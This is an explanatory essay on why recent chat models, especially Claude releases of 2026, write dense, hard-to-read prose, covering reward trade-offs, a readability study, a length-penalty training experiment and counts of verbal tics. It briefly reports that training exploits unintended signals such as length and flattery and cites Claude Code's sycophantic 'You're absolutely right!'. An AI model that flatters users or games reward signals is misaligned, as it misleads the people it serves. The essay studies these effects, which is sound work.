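If raters pick the better written of two answers 60% of the time, about 65 of them would have to compare the pair for the majority to be right 95% of the time. A program, by contrast, needs to run the tests only once. A reward model reduces the number of raters needed per pair by pooling choices over many different answers, but Lambert points out that training readily exploits signals nobody meant to reward, such as length and flattery.

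The people who write and rate training data have a financial reason to avoid rich prose. Companies often pay them per item, so they earn less when a text takes a long time to read. Most ChatGPT users also want information quickly, while good writing, in Lambert's view, often takes longer to process.

Averaging over many users works against a distinctive voice. If half the readers rate a text 10 out of 10 and the other half rate it 2, it averages 6 and ranks below a bland text that everyone rates 7. Lambert adds that companies train models to stay neutral on sensitive topics and avoid strong opinions, although the best writing "unabashedly shares a clear opinion".

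These pressures would produce bland prose, a common complaint about older chat models. They are a poor explanation for prose that people can't follow, because raters in a hurry should prefer answers that are easy to read, and a company that wants to please the average user has good reason to avoid jargon.

Lambert's points about competing goals apply more directly to GPT-5.2. Developers balance many qualities in preference training, and the more rewards they combine, the harder it is for any one to stand out. Lambert sees no company willing to trade mathematics or coding ability for slightly better prose, because the money in AI is elsewhere. People will never read most of what AI agents write, and Lambert says literary prose would make the models worse for most of what Lambert uses them for.

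The essay draws on experience and contains no measurements. Some of that experience is first-hand. While preparing a new Olmo release, many on the team preferred versions with lower scores on tests such as LMArena. People also praised the creative writing of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models, which Lambert attributes to careful work on the data or the training, so the neglect of writing at other companies is partly a choice.

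### When neglect becomes decline

If developers stop working on a skill, and nothing else in the training affects it, new models should be about as good at it as old ones. For the prose to get worse, something in the training has to harm it, and a small invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody rewards bad writing.

Suppose the total reward for an answer is the share of tests its code passes, plus *w* times a score for clarity between 0 and 1. The model can work in either of two styles:

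| Style | Tests passed | Clarity | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 70% | 0.8 | 0.70 + 0.8*w* |
| Terse notes | 70% | 0.4 | 0.70 + 0.4*w* |

Both styles pass the same number of tests here, so any positive *w* favours full sentences. If *w* is zero, both styles earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one and neglecting the writing does no harm.

Suppose that terse notes pass 75% of the tests, perhaps because they leave more of a fixed token limit for the work. Their total becomes 0.75 + 0.4*w*, which is higher than the total for full sentences whenever *w* is below 0.125. A company that sets *w* at 0.1 rewards clarity, but its training will still make the model less clear. If the company later makes the coding tasks count for twice as much, *w* has to exceed 0.25 for full sentences to score higher, so a reward for clarity that was large enough for one model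 can be too small for the next.

Neglect can also make the prose worse without any such push, because a company that trains a new base model has to teach it again how to write as an assistant. If the company puts less work into this than last time, the new model may write worse from the start.

The company could find out which of these happened by testing copies of the model saved at different points in post-training. If the prose is clear after training on example answers but gets worse during training on code, the training on code is doing harm. If the prose is poor from the start and stays the same, neglect is enough to explain it. Altman's remarks fit either pattern. Clark and colleagues found that hard-to-read constructions became more common when the Olmo developers trained their model to reason, which looks more like harm, though the finding comes from a different company's models.

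### Claudish

The complaints about Claude are easier to date. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists the releases of Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Users came to treat Opus 4.6, the model before these, as the last Claude that wrote well. Tom's Guide's *I spent 24 hours with Claude Opus 4.6* calls its answers "cohesive and conceptually elegant", though the reviewer also found that its nuance could feel like verbosity to someone in a hurry.

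Claude had verbal tics long before Opus 4.7. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an exchange from July 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked a user whether to delete some code. The user typed "Yes please", and Claude Code answered, "You're absolutely right!" The phrase was silly and repetitive but easy to understand. It became notorious, and by September a website was counting how often Claude said it each day.

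The phrases that users noticed in 2026 can make the meaning harder to understand. University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* gives "load-bearing" and "gated on" as typical of Claudish. A load-bearing wall holds up part of a building, so Claude calls a line of code or an assumption load-bearing when something else would fail without it. If a release is gated on a review, it can't go ahead until the review is done. In an invented example, "The retry is load-bearing and the release is gated on it" means that other parts of the program would break without the code that tries again after a failure, and that nobody can release the program until that code works. A reader who knows both terms understands the sentence at once, but anyone else has to work out what each one means.

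A user filed a complaint about "load-bearing" on 26 April, ten days after the release of Opus 4.7. Jadhav also reports one user's count, in which the term appeared 0.5 times per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6's output and 12.0 times in Opus 4.7's.

Jadhav calls one user's count "a thin basis" for a 24-fold increase, and gives no sample size. If the user had only 20,000 words from each model, the counts would be 1 and 24. Sampling error alone could make that ratio far too high, though the true increase would probably still be at least about fourfold. A greater risk is that the user gave the two models different kinds of work. The count also isn't compared with human writing.

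Some of that spring's complaints about Claude were not about its prose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a month of reports about worse responses to three changes: a new default for how much the model reasons, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction meant to make it less verbose. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April. The complaint about "load-bearing" came six days later, and users kept reporting the term in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so these changes are unlikely to explain it.

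The complaints grew louder after Opus 5 was released. On 20 August, The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, counted three threads in 24 hours from people who couldn't read what Opus 5 wrote. A developer with ten years' experience said its sentences barely parsed, and another had stopped working on side projects because of its prose. Commenters advised going back to Opus 4.6 or asking the model to rephrase. These threads were among the day's most popular posts on two forums, so they show that some heavy users had the problem, but not how many.

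They also describe more than one problem. Deng's Claudish packs too much into too few words, but according to the newsletter's summary of the threads, Opus 5 padded its answers with filler and self-corrections. Maier likewise mentions complaints that it buried answers in explanation. A long answer made up of dense sentences has both faults, but fixing one may worsen the other. Around the time of these threads, Anthropic added a "Concise" setting to Claude Code that puts the result first and drops the preamble. This should reduce padding, but it could make dense sentences denser.

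Many users added rules against "load-bearing" to a file of standing instructions, but according to Jadhav, the model still uses the phrase with those rules in its context. This is surprising because Boggia's one-line instruction cut Claude's use of "not X but Y" by about 70%. But Boggia asked for short texts, while these users were in long programming sessions, where a rule given at the start may have less effect.

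### Counting a style in public code

Programmers who want to change a shared project submit a pull request, which contains the new code and a written description of it. The programmer Louis Abraham collected these descriptions from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and used software to sort them into eight groups by their wording. Gruber (2026) quotes Abraham's finding that one group grew from 1.0% of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Abraham updates the data daily.

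The software formed the groups from the words alone, without a list of suspect phrases, so it wasn't limited to the tics that people already complain about. But it had to put every description into one of the eight groups, even if none fit well, so the 45% will include some that people wrote.

The figure also depends on both the share of descriptions Claude writes and the fraction of those that are in this style. If Claude wrote 2% of all descriptions at the start and half of those were in the style, the figure would be 1%. It would rise to 45% if Claude later wrote 90% of descriptions with no change in its style, or if it wrote half of them and 90% of those were in the style. The growth shows how common the style has become in public code, but to show that Claude itself had changed, Abraham would have to compare descriptions from known versions of the model.

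People are picking up the vocabulary too. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, now catches himself using "byte-identical", which describes files that match exactly. He built a translator that turns Claudish into plainer English, with a dictionary of its expressions, and the tool has had more than a million views on X. Deng noticed that many of the words already existed in technical fields, and that Claude draws on more of these fields than any one person could know.

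As programmers adopt "load-bearing", the human rate will rise and Claude's overuse ratio will fall in later measurements, even if Claude uses the term as much as ever. A researcher who took the human baseline from GitHub in 2026 would also collect a lot of Claude's writing. Text from before 2025 is a safer baseline, but it will become more dated every year.

### Kernion's explanation: writing for other models

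On 23 September 2026, the day after Opus 5.5 was released, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, explained why Opus 4.6 had been the last Claude to write well. *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises the explanation. According to Kernion, Anthropic had focused more on mathematics and code in the later models, and had also trained them heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models. Kernion considers the latter the main source of Claudish, because it taught Claude to write for models instead of people.

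Kernion compared the effect to autistic people who talk only to one another and develop a way of speaking that works well within the group but is hard for outsiders to follow. A language model has a far larger working memory than a person and picks up on subtler cues, so a style that suits the model will seem too dense to a person. For example, if a report defines a label once and uses it again 3,000 words later, a model can still connect the two, but a person has probably forgotten the definition and has to search for it.

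IT之家 doesn't describe the training itself, but one possible arrangement shows how it could work:

1. One model studies a problem and writes an explanation of it.
2. A second model receives the explanation and tries to finish the task.
3. A program checks the result.
4. If the result is correct, training makes the first model more likely to write such explanations.

No person reads the explanation at any step. An undefined abbreviation does no harm as long as the second model can work it out, and a dense explanation may even do better because it fits more facts into the same space. A weaker second model would need more spelled out. But even a weak model can easily look back over thousands of words, so writing for it wouldn't necessarily produce text that suits people.

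This is a stronger claim than Altman's. A model trained this way is rewarded for prose that people find difficult when that prose helps another model. According to Kernion, the root problem is that some rewards make text easier for models to understand and others make it easier for people. The more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward concise explanations that people can follow, just as clarity needed a larger reward in the example with *w* once coding counted for more.

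Kernion's job makes the explanation credible, but he gave no data, and he offered it a day after Anthropic had released a model that was supposed to fix the problem. Researchers outside Anthropic could test part of it by taking a set of Claude's technical reports, writing a plain version of each with the same content, and asking people and models questions about both. If Kernion is right, the plain versions should help people a great deal and models very little. If models also did better with the plain versions, that would suggest Claudish is simply bad writing for any reader.

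The explanation also fits some Claudish phrases better than others. "Gated on the review" is shorter than "can't go ahead until the review is done", and a model can understand it just as well. But "load-bearing" is longer than "essential" and no easier for a model to understand, so a reward for dense explanations gives no obvious reason to prefer it. It may instead have spread as "goblin" did, through a reward that happened to favour answers containing it. Writing for other models also doesn't explain the filler that people complained about in Opus 5, unless the repetition helped the models that read the explanations.

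### Rival guesses

Users have suggested several other causes, none of which Anthropic has confirmed. One is that a stronger model, rather than people, scored Claude's answers in training. Unlike in Kernion's account, Claude would still be writing for a human user, but the model judging it would have less trouble with dense prose than that user and so wouldn't mark it down. This is plausible, since jargon that people disliked barely affected the scores from the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Anthropic could check by having its judge score the dense and plain versions of the same reports and comparing the scores with people's choices.

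Another guess is that new models learn from text that older ones wrote, so each generation exaggerates the habits of the last. OpenAI described such a loop for the goblins. But slow accumulation from the web would not easily explain a sudden jump between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, if the one user's count is roughly right. A new batch of example answers from another model could cause a jump, but the developers would have chosen to use them, and this wouldn't explain where the other model got the habit.

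Some programmers suspect that Claude uses "load-bearing" so often because of the hidden instructions that Claude Code adds to every conversation. One of them reported that Claude, when asked to avoid the term, replied that its instructions contained it. A model's account of its own instructions isn't reliable, but the guess is easy to test by giving Claude the same tasks with and without the Claude Code prompt. If the prompt is responsible, the term should become much rarer without it. That still wouldn't explain why the surrounding prose is so dense.

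Watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's choice of words so that software can recognise the text, is an unlikely cause. Claude had not yet started using it when Gruber wrote about it in late August, and by then people had been complaining about "load-bearing" for four months. Watermarking might make Claude more repetitive in future. Gruber notes that Google, in its paper on the method Anthropic plans to use, acknowledges that the method makes different answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike.

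### Opus 5.5

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its publicity. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports the company as saying that users of Opus 5 had been concerned about its communication and that Opus 5.5 communicates better. An engineer at a trading company called Opus 5.5's writing "easy to follow and more coherent than Opus 5's", and another at the payments company Ramp said it "writes like a good colleague". In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), published six days after the Opus release, Anthropic also said that both new models write more clearly than the previous generation.

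Anthropic gave these testers early access and chose which of their comments to publish, so their praise is weak evidence. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports an outside count by the marketing agency Graphite that is consistent with their praise, although it measures word choice and not how hard the text is to read.

All these comparisons are with Opus 5 and its generation, which had set a low standard. Kernion said that Opus 5.5 strikes a better balance and that no model since Opus 4.6 had been as satisfying to read. IT之家 adds that this doesn't mean Opus 5.5 has overtaken Opus 4.6. It quotes Kernion as saying that the problem is hard and that work on it will continue. Only a blind comparison of Opus 5.5 with Opus 4.6 could show whether Claude's prose has recovered.

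Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports gains over Opus 5 in coding and in mathematical and scientific reasoning. If the model also writes more clearly than Opus 5, that counts against the idea that training on code has to ruin a model's prose. One would expect this result if Kernion is right and Anthropic raised the reward for explanations that people can follow, as a developer in the earlier example could do by setting *w* above 0.125.

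## An experiment on hard-to-read AI prose and length penalties

The complaints about Claudish and the explanations for it included almost no measurements of how hard the prose is to read. In October 2026, Clark and colleagues measured this indirectly. They counted constructions that slow readers down in laboratory experiments in text by 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They then trained a small model with a length penalty to test whether the penalty changes its grammar.

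### Six features that can slow a reader

People read a word faster when they can predict it from the words before it. The researchers therefore counted pairs of adjacent words that never occur in a large reference collection. One such pair is "verified red", which Opus 5 used four times in one conversation to describe tests. The researchers also calculated how improbable each word was, given the two before it. Leaving out common, predictable words tends to produce more rare pairs, because it puts the informative words side by side.

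A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. The further apart they are, the longer a reader has to keep the earlier one in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that a guitar "sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords", with eight words between "guitar" and "teaches". Longer sentences have longer gaps, so the researchers adjusted for sentence length. They also dropped sentences of more than 30 words, which are probably the hardest to follow.

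In "the house that the contractors built", the house is the object of "built" but comes before it. Readers find such object relative clauses harder than clauses in the usual order, as in "the contractors that built the house". Writers can also drop "that", as Kimi K2.5 did in "leave the job you hate", which leaves no word to signal that a clause is starting.

Stacked nouns leave the reader to work out which words belong together. The newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" famously seems to describe a squad helping a dog to bite someone. Kimi K2.5 wrote of a "class-time shutdown requirement", meaning a rule that students must turn off their phones during lessons. The study counts stacks of three or more nouns.

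Nouns used as verbs cause a different problem. A reader who sees "calendar it" may first read "calendar" as a noun and then have to reread it as a verb. An established verb such as "bottle", in "bottle the whiskey", doesn't cause this problem.

The last feature is an inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In the coding sessions, a function "swallows" an error, and a difference between two cases "bites" when it causes a problem. Readers use whether a noun is living to guess who is doing what to whom. A mismatch can produce a brain response called the P600, which researchers associate with reanalysing a sentence.

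Most of these constructions save words. "Bites" is shorter than "causes an issue", and "calendar it" is shorter than "put it on your calendar". Long dependencies are the exception, since they don't obviously make a sentence shorter.

The counts also include many sentences that are easy to read. The examples of nouns used as verbs include "cushions price spikes" and "mirrors real-world challenges", which few adults would find difficult. One relative clause without "that" is "activities they care about", from a school essay by GPT-5.6 Terra. An automatic classifier decided which verbs and subjects counted as unusual, and Clark and colleagues give no error rate for it. A text with higher counts is more likely to be hard to read, but some of the increase may come from easy sentences.

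### Chats, coding sessions and essays

Nine of the 14 models were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, some of them base models.

All the models except the two base models held ten casual conversations each, 120 in total, on topics such as learning the guitar at 40. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user, and most conversations ran to 12 replies. The nine larger models also worked on five public programming projects each. In these 45 sessions, they looked for bugs, fixed them and answered questions from a simulated owner who didn't know the code in detail. All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in total.

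The researchers analysed only the text a user would read at the end of each turn, not the notes a model writes between steps of a programming job. They replaced file names and fragments of code with a placeholder so an odd variable name wouldn't count as a rare word.

The researchers used film and television subtitles, StackExchange posts and 2,934 student essays with high marks as human text. In chat and coding, some features have no human baseline. The subtitles and StackExchange posts were already the reference for rare word pairs, so they couldn't also be the baseline for that feature, and the researchers didn't count inanimate subjects or nouns used as verbs in them.

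So only the essays support one of the study's main findings, that all nine larger models use more rare word combinations and more inanimate subjects than people do. The people were American students in grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. A good journalist would probably also use rarer word pairs than a 14-year-old. On the other hand, the researchers left the students' spelling mistakes in place, and a misspelled word turns an ordinary pair into one that never occurs in the reference text. Without the mistakes, the gap between models and students would be larger.

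### Into Japanese and back

A report on an obscure bug needs unusual words whoever writes it. To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues used a program to translate each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back into English. In an invented example, "Calendar it" might come back as "Put it on your calendar", which means the same thing but doesn't use a noun as a verb. If a construction is rarer after translation, across thousands of sentences, the model could evidently have expressed the same content without it. The researchers used Japanese because a language unrelated to English tends to give more varied paraphrases.

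This method controls for subject matter better than any comparison with human writing could, but it is biased because translation programs tend to produce common wording. The round trip would make a novelist's prose plainer too, so a drop in rare word pairs doesn't by itself show that the original was unlike human writing. The researchers could have checked this directly by running the student essays or the StackExchange posts through the same program, but they report no such test. The Llama models provide a partial check, because their text changed little when it went through the program. The bias therefore can't fully explain the larger changes in other models' text.

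The result for "that" needs particular care because Japanese has no word corresponding to "that" in "the book that I read". The Japanese sentence therefore doesn't show whether the English original included the word, and the program may add or omit it when translating back. If the back-translation contains more "that"s than the original, the reason may simply be that the program tends to use the word.

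### Results by model and setting

In all three settings, nearly all the larger models used rare word pairs, nouns as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that" more often than in their own translated sentences. They used fewer object relative clauses with "that", so they weren't using more relative clauses of every kind.

Stacked nouns and long dependencies were also more common in the models' own chat and coding replies than in the translations. But in the essays, translation significantly changed how often stacked nouns appeared for only two models, and dependencies stayed the same length or became slightly longer.

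Most of the other effects were smaller in the essays too. The researchers suspect that long conversations encourage compression, whereas each essay answers a single request. If so, the first reply in a chat should be easier to read than the twelfth. They could check this in the conversations they already have. Another possible explanation is that school essays have firm conventions, which leave a model less room for its own habits.

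Translation had little effect for either the base or the post-trained version of Llama 3.1, so post-training doesn't always produce this style. In the Olmo family, the effects were small in the base model, larger in Instruct (the chat version), and as large as the frontier models' in Think (the reasoning version). Instruct and Think were both built on that base model, and all three have 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the increase.

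According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, the developers first trained the base model on example answers with long reasoning, which produced an early version of Think. They finished Think with preference training and reinforcement learning. To make Instruct, they trained the early version of Think on new example answers, then applied separate versions of those two stages. Base, Instruct and Think are therefore not three successive steps in one training process, and Instruct's plainer style may mean that its later training removed some density.

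Think might also have copied its style. Its example answers came largely from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, while the developers used GPT-4.1 to update many of Instruct's. To separate copying from the effect of rewards, someone would have to run the same counts on Think after each of its three stages of post-training. (A technical fault also meant that Think received a different system prompt from the other models in the chats and essays, which may account for some of the difference.)

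Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, covering seven measures in each of three settings. In eight of them, the two models' 95% intervals didn't overlap. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, Opus 5.5 would score lower in 19 or more about once in 9,000 tries. They aren't independent, because a text with many rare pairs will usually also score badly for improbable words. Each model also had only five coding sessions. Still, chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. The result is stronger evidence than early testers' praise for Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 writes more clearly, because the researchers applied the same measures to both models.

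Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, concludes from Opus 5.5 that readability is a training choice. That seems right, especially since the newer model is also better at programming. But the study can't show whether Claude's readability has recovered, because it didn't include Opus 4.6. It also doesn't measure a decline over the years, because its oldest models, the Llamas from 2024 and the Olmo models from 2025, are all small and so differ from the frontier models in size as well as age.

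### Training a small model to save words

Clark and colleagues propose that dense prose comes from training that rewards correct answers while limiting how much text a model can use. They couldn't retrain a frontier model to test this, so they built a miniature version of that training with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba.

The model's task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Given the event "mail" with "he", "a book" and "the kids", it could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both are correct, and the first is one token shorter. The reward for a sentence *y* was

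*R(y)* = *c(y)* × *f(y)* − λ × *length of y*

where *c(y)* is 1 if the sentence contains every part of the event in the right role and 0 otherwise. The term *f(y)* is 1 if the output is a single, properly punctuated sentence and 0 otherwise. Length is the number of tokens, and λ is the charge for each one. The researchers tried charges of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.

Suppose the penalty per token, λ, is 0.01 and the model writes "the book that the professor wrote" in a correct sentence of 12 tokens. The reward is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Without "that", the sentence has 11 tokens and the reward is 0.89. Leaving out a required phrase of three tokens would add another 0.03 to the reward but lose the 1 point for correctness. The reward therefore favours cutting only words that the sentence can do without. At the highest penalty, where λ is 0.1, a correct sentence of ten tokens gets a reward of zero.

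For each event, the model wrote 16 sentences, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. If eight correct sentences had 11 tokens and eight had 12, the shorter ones' rewards would be only 0.005 above the average, but the difference would favor shorter sentences every time.

The researchers ran the training with and without a penalty for straying from the original model. The number β sets its strength, as in the formula for human feedback, and here it was either 0.04 or zero. When both forms are correct and the shorter one saves Δ tokens, the best possible outcome of training is

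*new odds of the short form* = *old odds* × e^(λΔ/β)

If the original model uses each form half the time and the short form saves one token, a λ of 0.01 with a β of 0.04 raises the short form's share to 56%. Raising λ to 0.1 brings it to 92%. With β at zero, nothing keeps the model close to the original, so the share keeps rising until training ends.

Each combination of λ and β had three runs with different random seeds, giving 24 trained models. With β at zero, every length penalty made the model strongly prefer the short form, dropping "that" in more than 98% of its correct sentences of the two trained types. With β at 0.04, the preference for short forms grew more gradually as the penalty increased.

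People are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict, which gives the listener some warning. A model that always omits "that" leaves readers without this warning. In "knew the answer was wrong", for example, a reader may briefly think that the person knew the answer.

In the runs with no length penalty and no pull, the model ended up using the short form anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. The reward was the same for both forms, yet a run could still settle on one and use it every time. The researchers treat this as the absence of a stable preference, which is correct for the runs as a group. The result also suggests that a tic can arise even if no rater likes it and the reward doesn't favour it, although three runs on a small model are weak evidence.

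### How far the habit spread

The researchers tested whether the model had learned a general preference for brevity by comparing the probabilities it gave to the short and long versions of constructions that were not in its training.

| Construction | Short form | Long form | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote | Strong shift to the short form |
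| In training | knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong | Strong shift to the short form |
| Similar to training | was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | Shift to the short form |
| Similar to training | spoke slowly so we could follow | spoke slowly so that we could follow | Shift to the short form |
| Distant from training | the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | Shift only when β was zero |
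| Distant from training | ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | None, but the short form was already near its maximum |
| Distant from training | left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | None |
| Distant from training | a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | None |

The habit of dropping "that" spread to new constructions where "that" is optional. Among the four distant constructions, only the possessive changed, and only without β. "All the cookies" had almost no room to change, so it provides little evidence either way. The lack of change in the other two is stronger evidence against a general preference for brevity, because their short forms save at least two tokens, while dropping "that" saves one.

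The possessive may have changed because it resembles a construction in the training. "Gave his wife a gift" drops the "to" of "gave a gift to his wife" and reverses the two nouns. "The old house's roof" likewise drops the "of" of "the roof of the old house" and reverses the nouns. If this resemblance explains the change, the model learned to omit certain words in certain patterns, and a company's model would need a much wider range of training tasks to become terse in general.

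### From one-sentence answers to Claude

These constructions include only one of the six features from the first part of the study, the object relative clause without "that". Several of the other short forms are no harder to read than the long ones, and "a falling branch hit it" is arguably easier. The experiment shows that a penalty on tokens can change a model's grammar while its answers stay correct, but it doesn't show that such a penalty produces "calendar it", stacked nouns or functions that silently ignore errors.

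The model is also tiny by current standards, and its answers were single sentences of at most 64 tokens. A larger model might generalise further from the same length penalty, or it might learn to save tokens in its private reasoning and leave its final answers unchanged.

Outsiders don't know how OpenAI and Anthropic penalize length, or whether they do. Two other developers have published methods that look quite different from the experiment's. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a penalty that is zero until an answer comes close to the maximum length, then rises steadily to 0.1 at the limit. If the limit is 32,000 tokens and the penalty begins at 28,000, an answer of 30,000 tokens loses 0.05, while answers of 300 and 500 tokens lose nothing. Training of this kind doesn't directly reward a model for dropping "that" from a short reply.

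The Olmo developers tried rewards that control length but left them out because they didn't improve performance. During Think's reinforcement learning, its outputs became slightly shorter at first and then slowly longer. Yet by these measures Think's prose was as dense as the frontier models' and denser than that of Instruct, which the developers deliberately steered towards brevity. This is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the idea that length penalties are to blame, since at least one model became dense without any.

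Even without an explicit penalty, a length limit can push a model toward shorter answers, because an answer that gets cut off usually fails. The Olmo developers suspect that something like this helped Instruct. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model could use at most 8,000 tokens per answer, and the developers think a more concise model could do more within that limit. Think could use about 32,000 tokens and averaged fewer than 15,000 in one set of measurements, so the limit would have affected mainly its longest attempts. Most of those tokens are reasoning, which the study of its prose didn't count.

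Setting β to zero, which removes the penalty for straying from the original model, makes the experiment more realistic in one respect. The Olmo developers also removed this penalty, and *Olmo 3* calls doing so a common practice. With β at zero, even the smallest per-token penalty made the short forms nearly universal. If a company did penalize every token under these conditions, a small penalty might be enough to have the same effect.

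There is also no direct evidence that the frontier models' sentences slow people down, because nobody timed readers or tested their comprehension. Physics arXiv Blog suggests that people may get used to such prose with practice, up to the limits of working memory. Regular users might come to read "load-bearing" as easily as "essential", but practice would help less when eight words separate a subject from its verb. A reading experiment could separate the effects of unfamiliar vocabulary and sentence structure by including both newcomers and daily Claude users.

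### Long answers made of short forms

A length penalty works against the usual effect of human feedback, since voters on public sites tend to choose the longer answer. Reward models can favor extra length even more than people do, and AI judges have the same bias. In a fifth of the preference pairs that GPT-4.1 judged for Olmo 3, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The Olmo developers had to limit the difference to 100 tokens in their chat data to keep the model from becoming wordy.

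Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to the score for each extra token, and the developers subtract 0.001 per token as a length penalty. Each extra token still raises the score by 0.001, so training makes answers longer despite the penalty. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think pressure to compress is more likely to come from training with verifiable rewards, where extra explanation doesn't raise the score.

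Both pressures can act on one model, because developers use different rewards for different requests. They might reward conversational answers for covering more, and code and mathematics for getting more done in fewer tokens. A model trained on both could end up writing long answers made of compressed sentences. That would fit the complaints about Opus 5, which readers found both padded and dense. But it would require a habit learned from code to spread to conversation, and the small model's habits spread to similar constructions but hardly at all to distant ones.

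Kernion's explanation, that Claude learned to write for other models, doesn't require a length penalty. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could train the small Qwen model without a length penalty and reward it whenever a second model correctly answered questions about Qwen's sentences. If "that" still disappeared, the lack of a human reader would be enough to explain the change.

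## Ten models on the same topics: do tics grow from version to version?

Clark and colleagues tested too few older models to show whether tics increase over time. Testing that requires giving successive versions of a model the same topics and comparing all their output with the same human text. Graphite, the marketing firm whose word counts supported the early testers of Opus 5.5, has done this on a large scale.

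For *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), published in September, the firm Graphite collected 10,000 articles that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, then had nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models each write 10,000 articles on the same topics. Two weeks later, *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (Graphite, 2026) added a tenth model and compared all ten on 9,974 topics. Graphite sells help with appearing in search results and AI answers, and *'This Matters'* (Dellinger, 2026) advises some skepticism about the firm's study. But Graphite has published the articles and the counts, so anyone can check them.

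### How Graphite counts a tic

Graphite looks for single words, phrases of two or three words, and patterns with a gap of up to three words, such as "why _ matters". An expression counts as a "tell" if the model uses it at least twice as often per word as the human writers do and it occurs in enough articles. A tell is roughly a tic, except that nobody has checked whether the context called for it. Matching the topics removes the most obvious false alarms, which are words that the subject requires.

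The total is a crude measure. An expression used at 2.1 times the human rate counts as much as "this matters", which Opus 5.5 uses at 116 times the human rate. If a model cut its 50 worst phrases from 100 times the human rate to three times, readers would notice, but the total wouldn't change. The total can also count one habit several times, since "this matters", "matters most" and "why _ matters" are separate entries on Opus 5.5's list.

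A second measure, word-distribution divergence, covers the whole vocabulary. Graphite calculates each word's share of the human text and of the model's text, then combines the differences into one number. A score of zero would mean that the model used every word exactly as often as people do. The measure ignores word order, so a model could score close to zero and still repeat the same phrases, as Massaro's results suggest.

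Graphite took the term "mannered prose" from Anthropic's advice to users, where it means metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements. Claude Opus 5 scored articles on 1,000 of the topics for mannered prose, from 0 to 100. It may miss flourishes that it also uses, which would make the score for its own articles too low.

The table combines Graphite's results with the more exact figures that Franzen reports.

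| Measure | People | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human word use | 0 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Mannered prose (0 to 100) | 6.65 | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |
| Tics by Graphite's count | none, by definition | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
| Em dashes compared with people | 1 | about 1 | about 0.005 | 0.12 |

### Old tics fade and new ones appear

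Graphite tracked 11 well-known tics, including "delve", "landscape" and formulaic endings. Their average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. Astra now uses these tics 29% less often than the human writers do. These results are partly due to the choice of tics. A tic becomes well known because older models overused it, so the list leaves out any that newer models have picked up.

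The full counts show less improvement. Astra has slightly more tics than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and only 45% of the tics found in either model occur in both. Given the two totals, that works out to roughly 2,300 shared tics and 1,400 that are new in Astra. For example, Sol's articles use "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra's, while Astra's use "need not" 17 times as often as Sol's.

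Some of this turnover is probably noise, because an expression that falls from 2.1 to 1.9 times the human rate drops off the list. But noise is unlikely to explain 14-fold and 17-fold changes in fairly common phrases. Graphite could measure the noise by having Sol write a second set of articles and checking how many of the same tics reappeared.

Claude's total number of tics fell from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6 and 2,666 in Opus 5. Opus 5's use of single words was also closer to people's than Opus 4's was, but its mannered-prose score was 19% higher. Opus 5 drew the loudest complaints about its prose, and Opus 4.6 was the model that users missed, so the number of tics doesn't seem to be what bothered them. The mannered-prose score fits the complaints better, although many of the complaints came from programming sessions and the texts measured here are web articles.

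All the measures in the table fell from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, but the number of tics fell by only 4%. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 does. But Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often.

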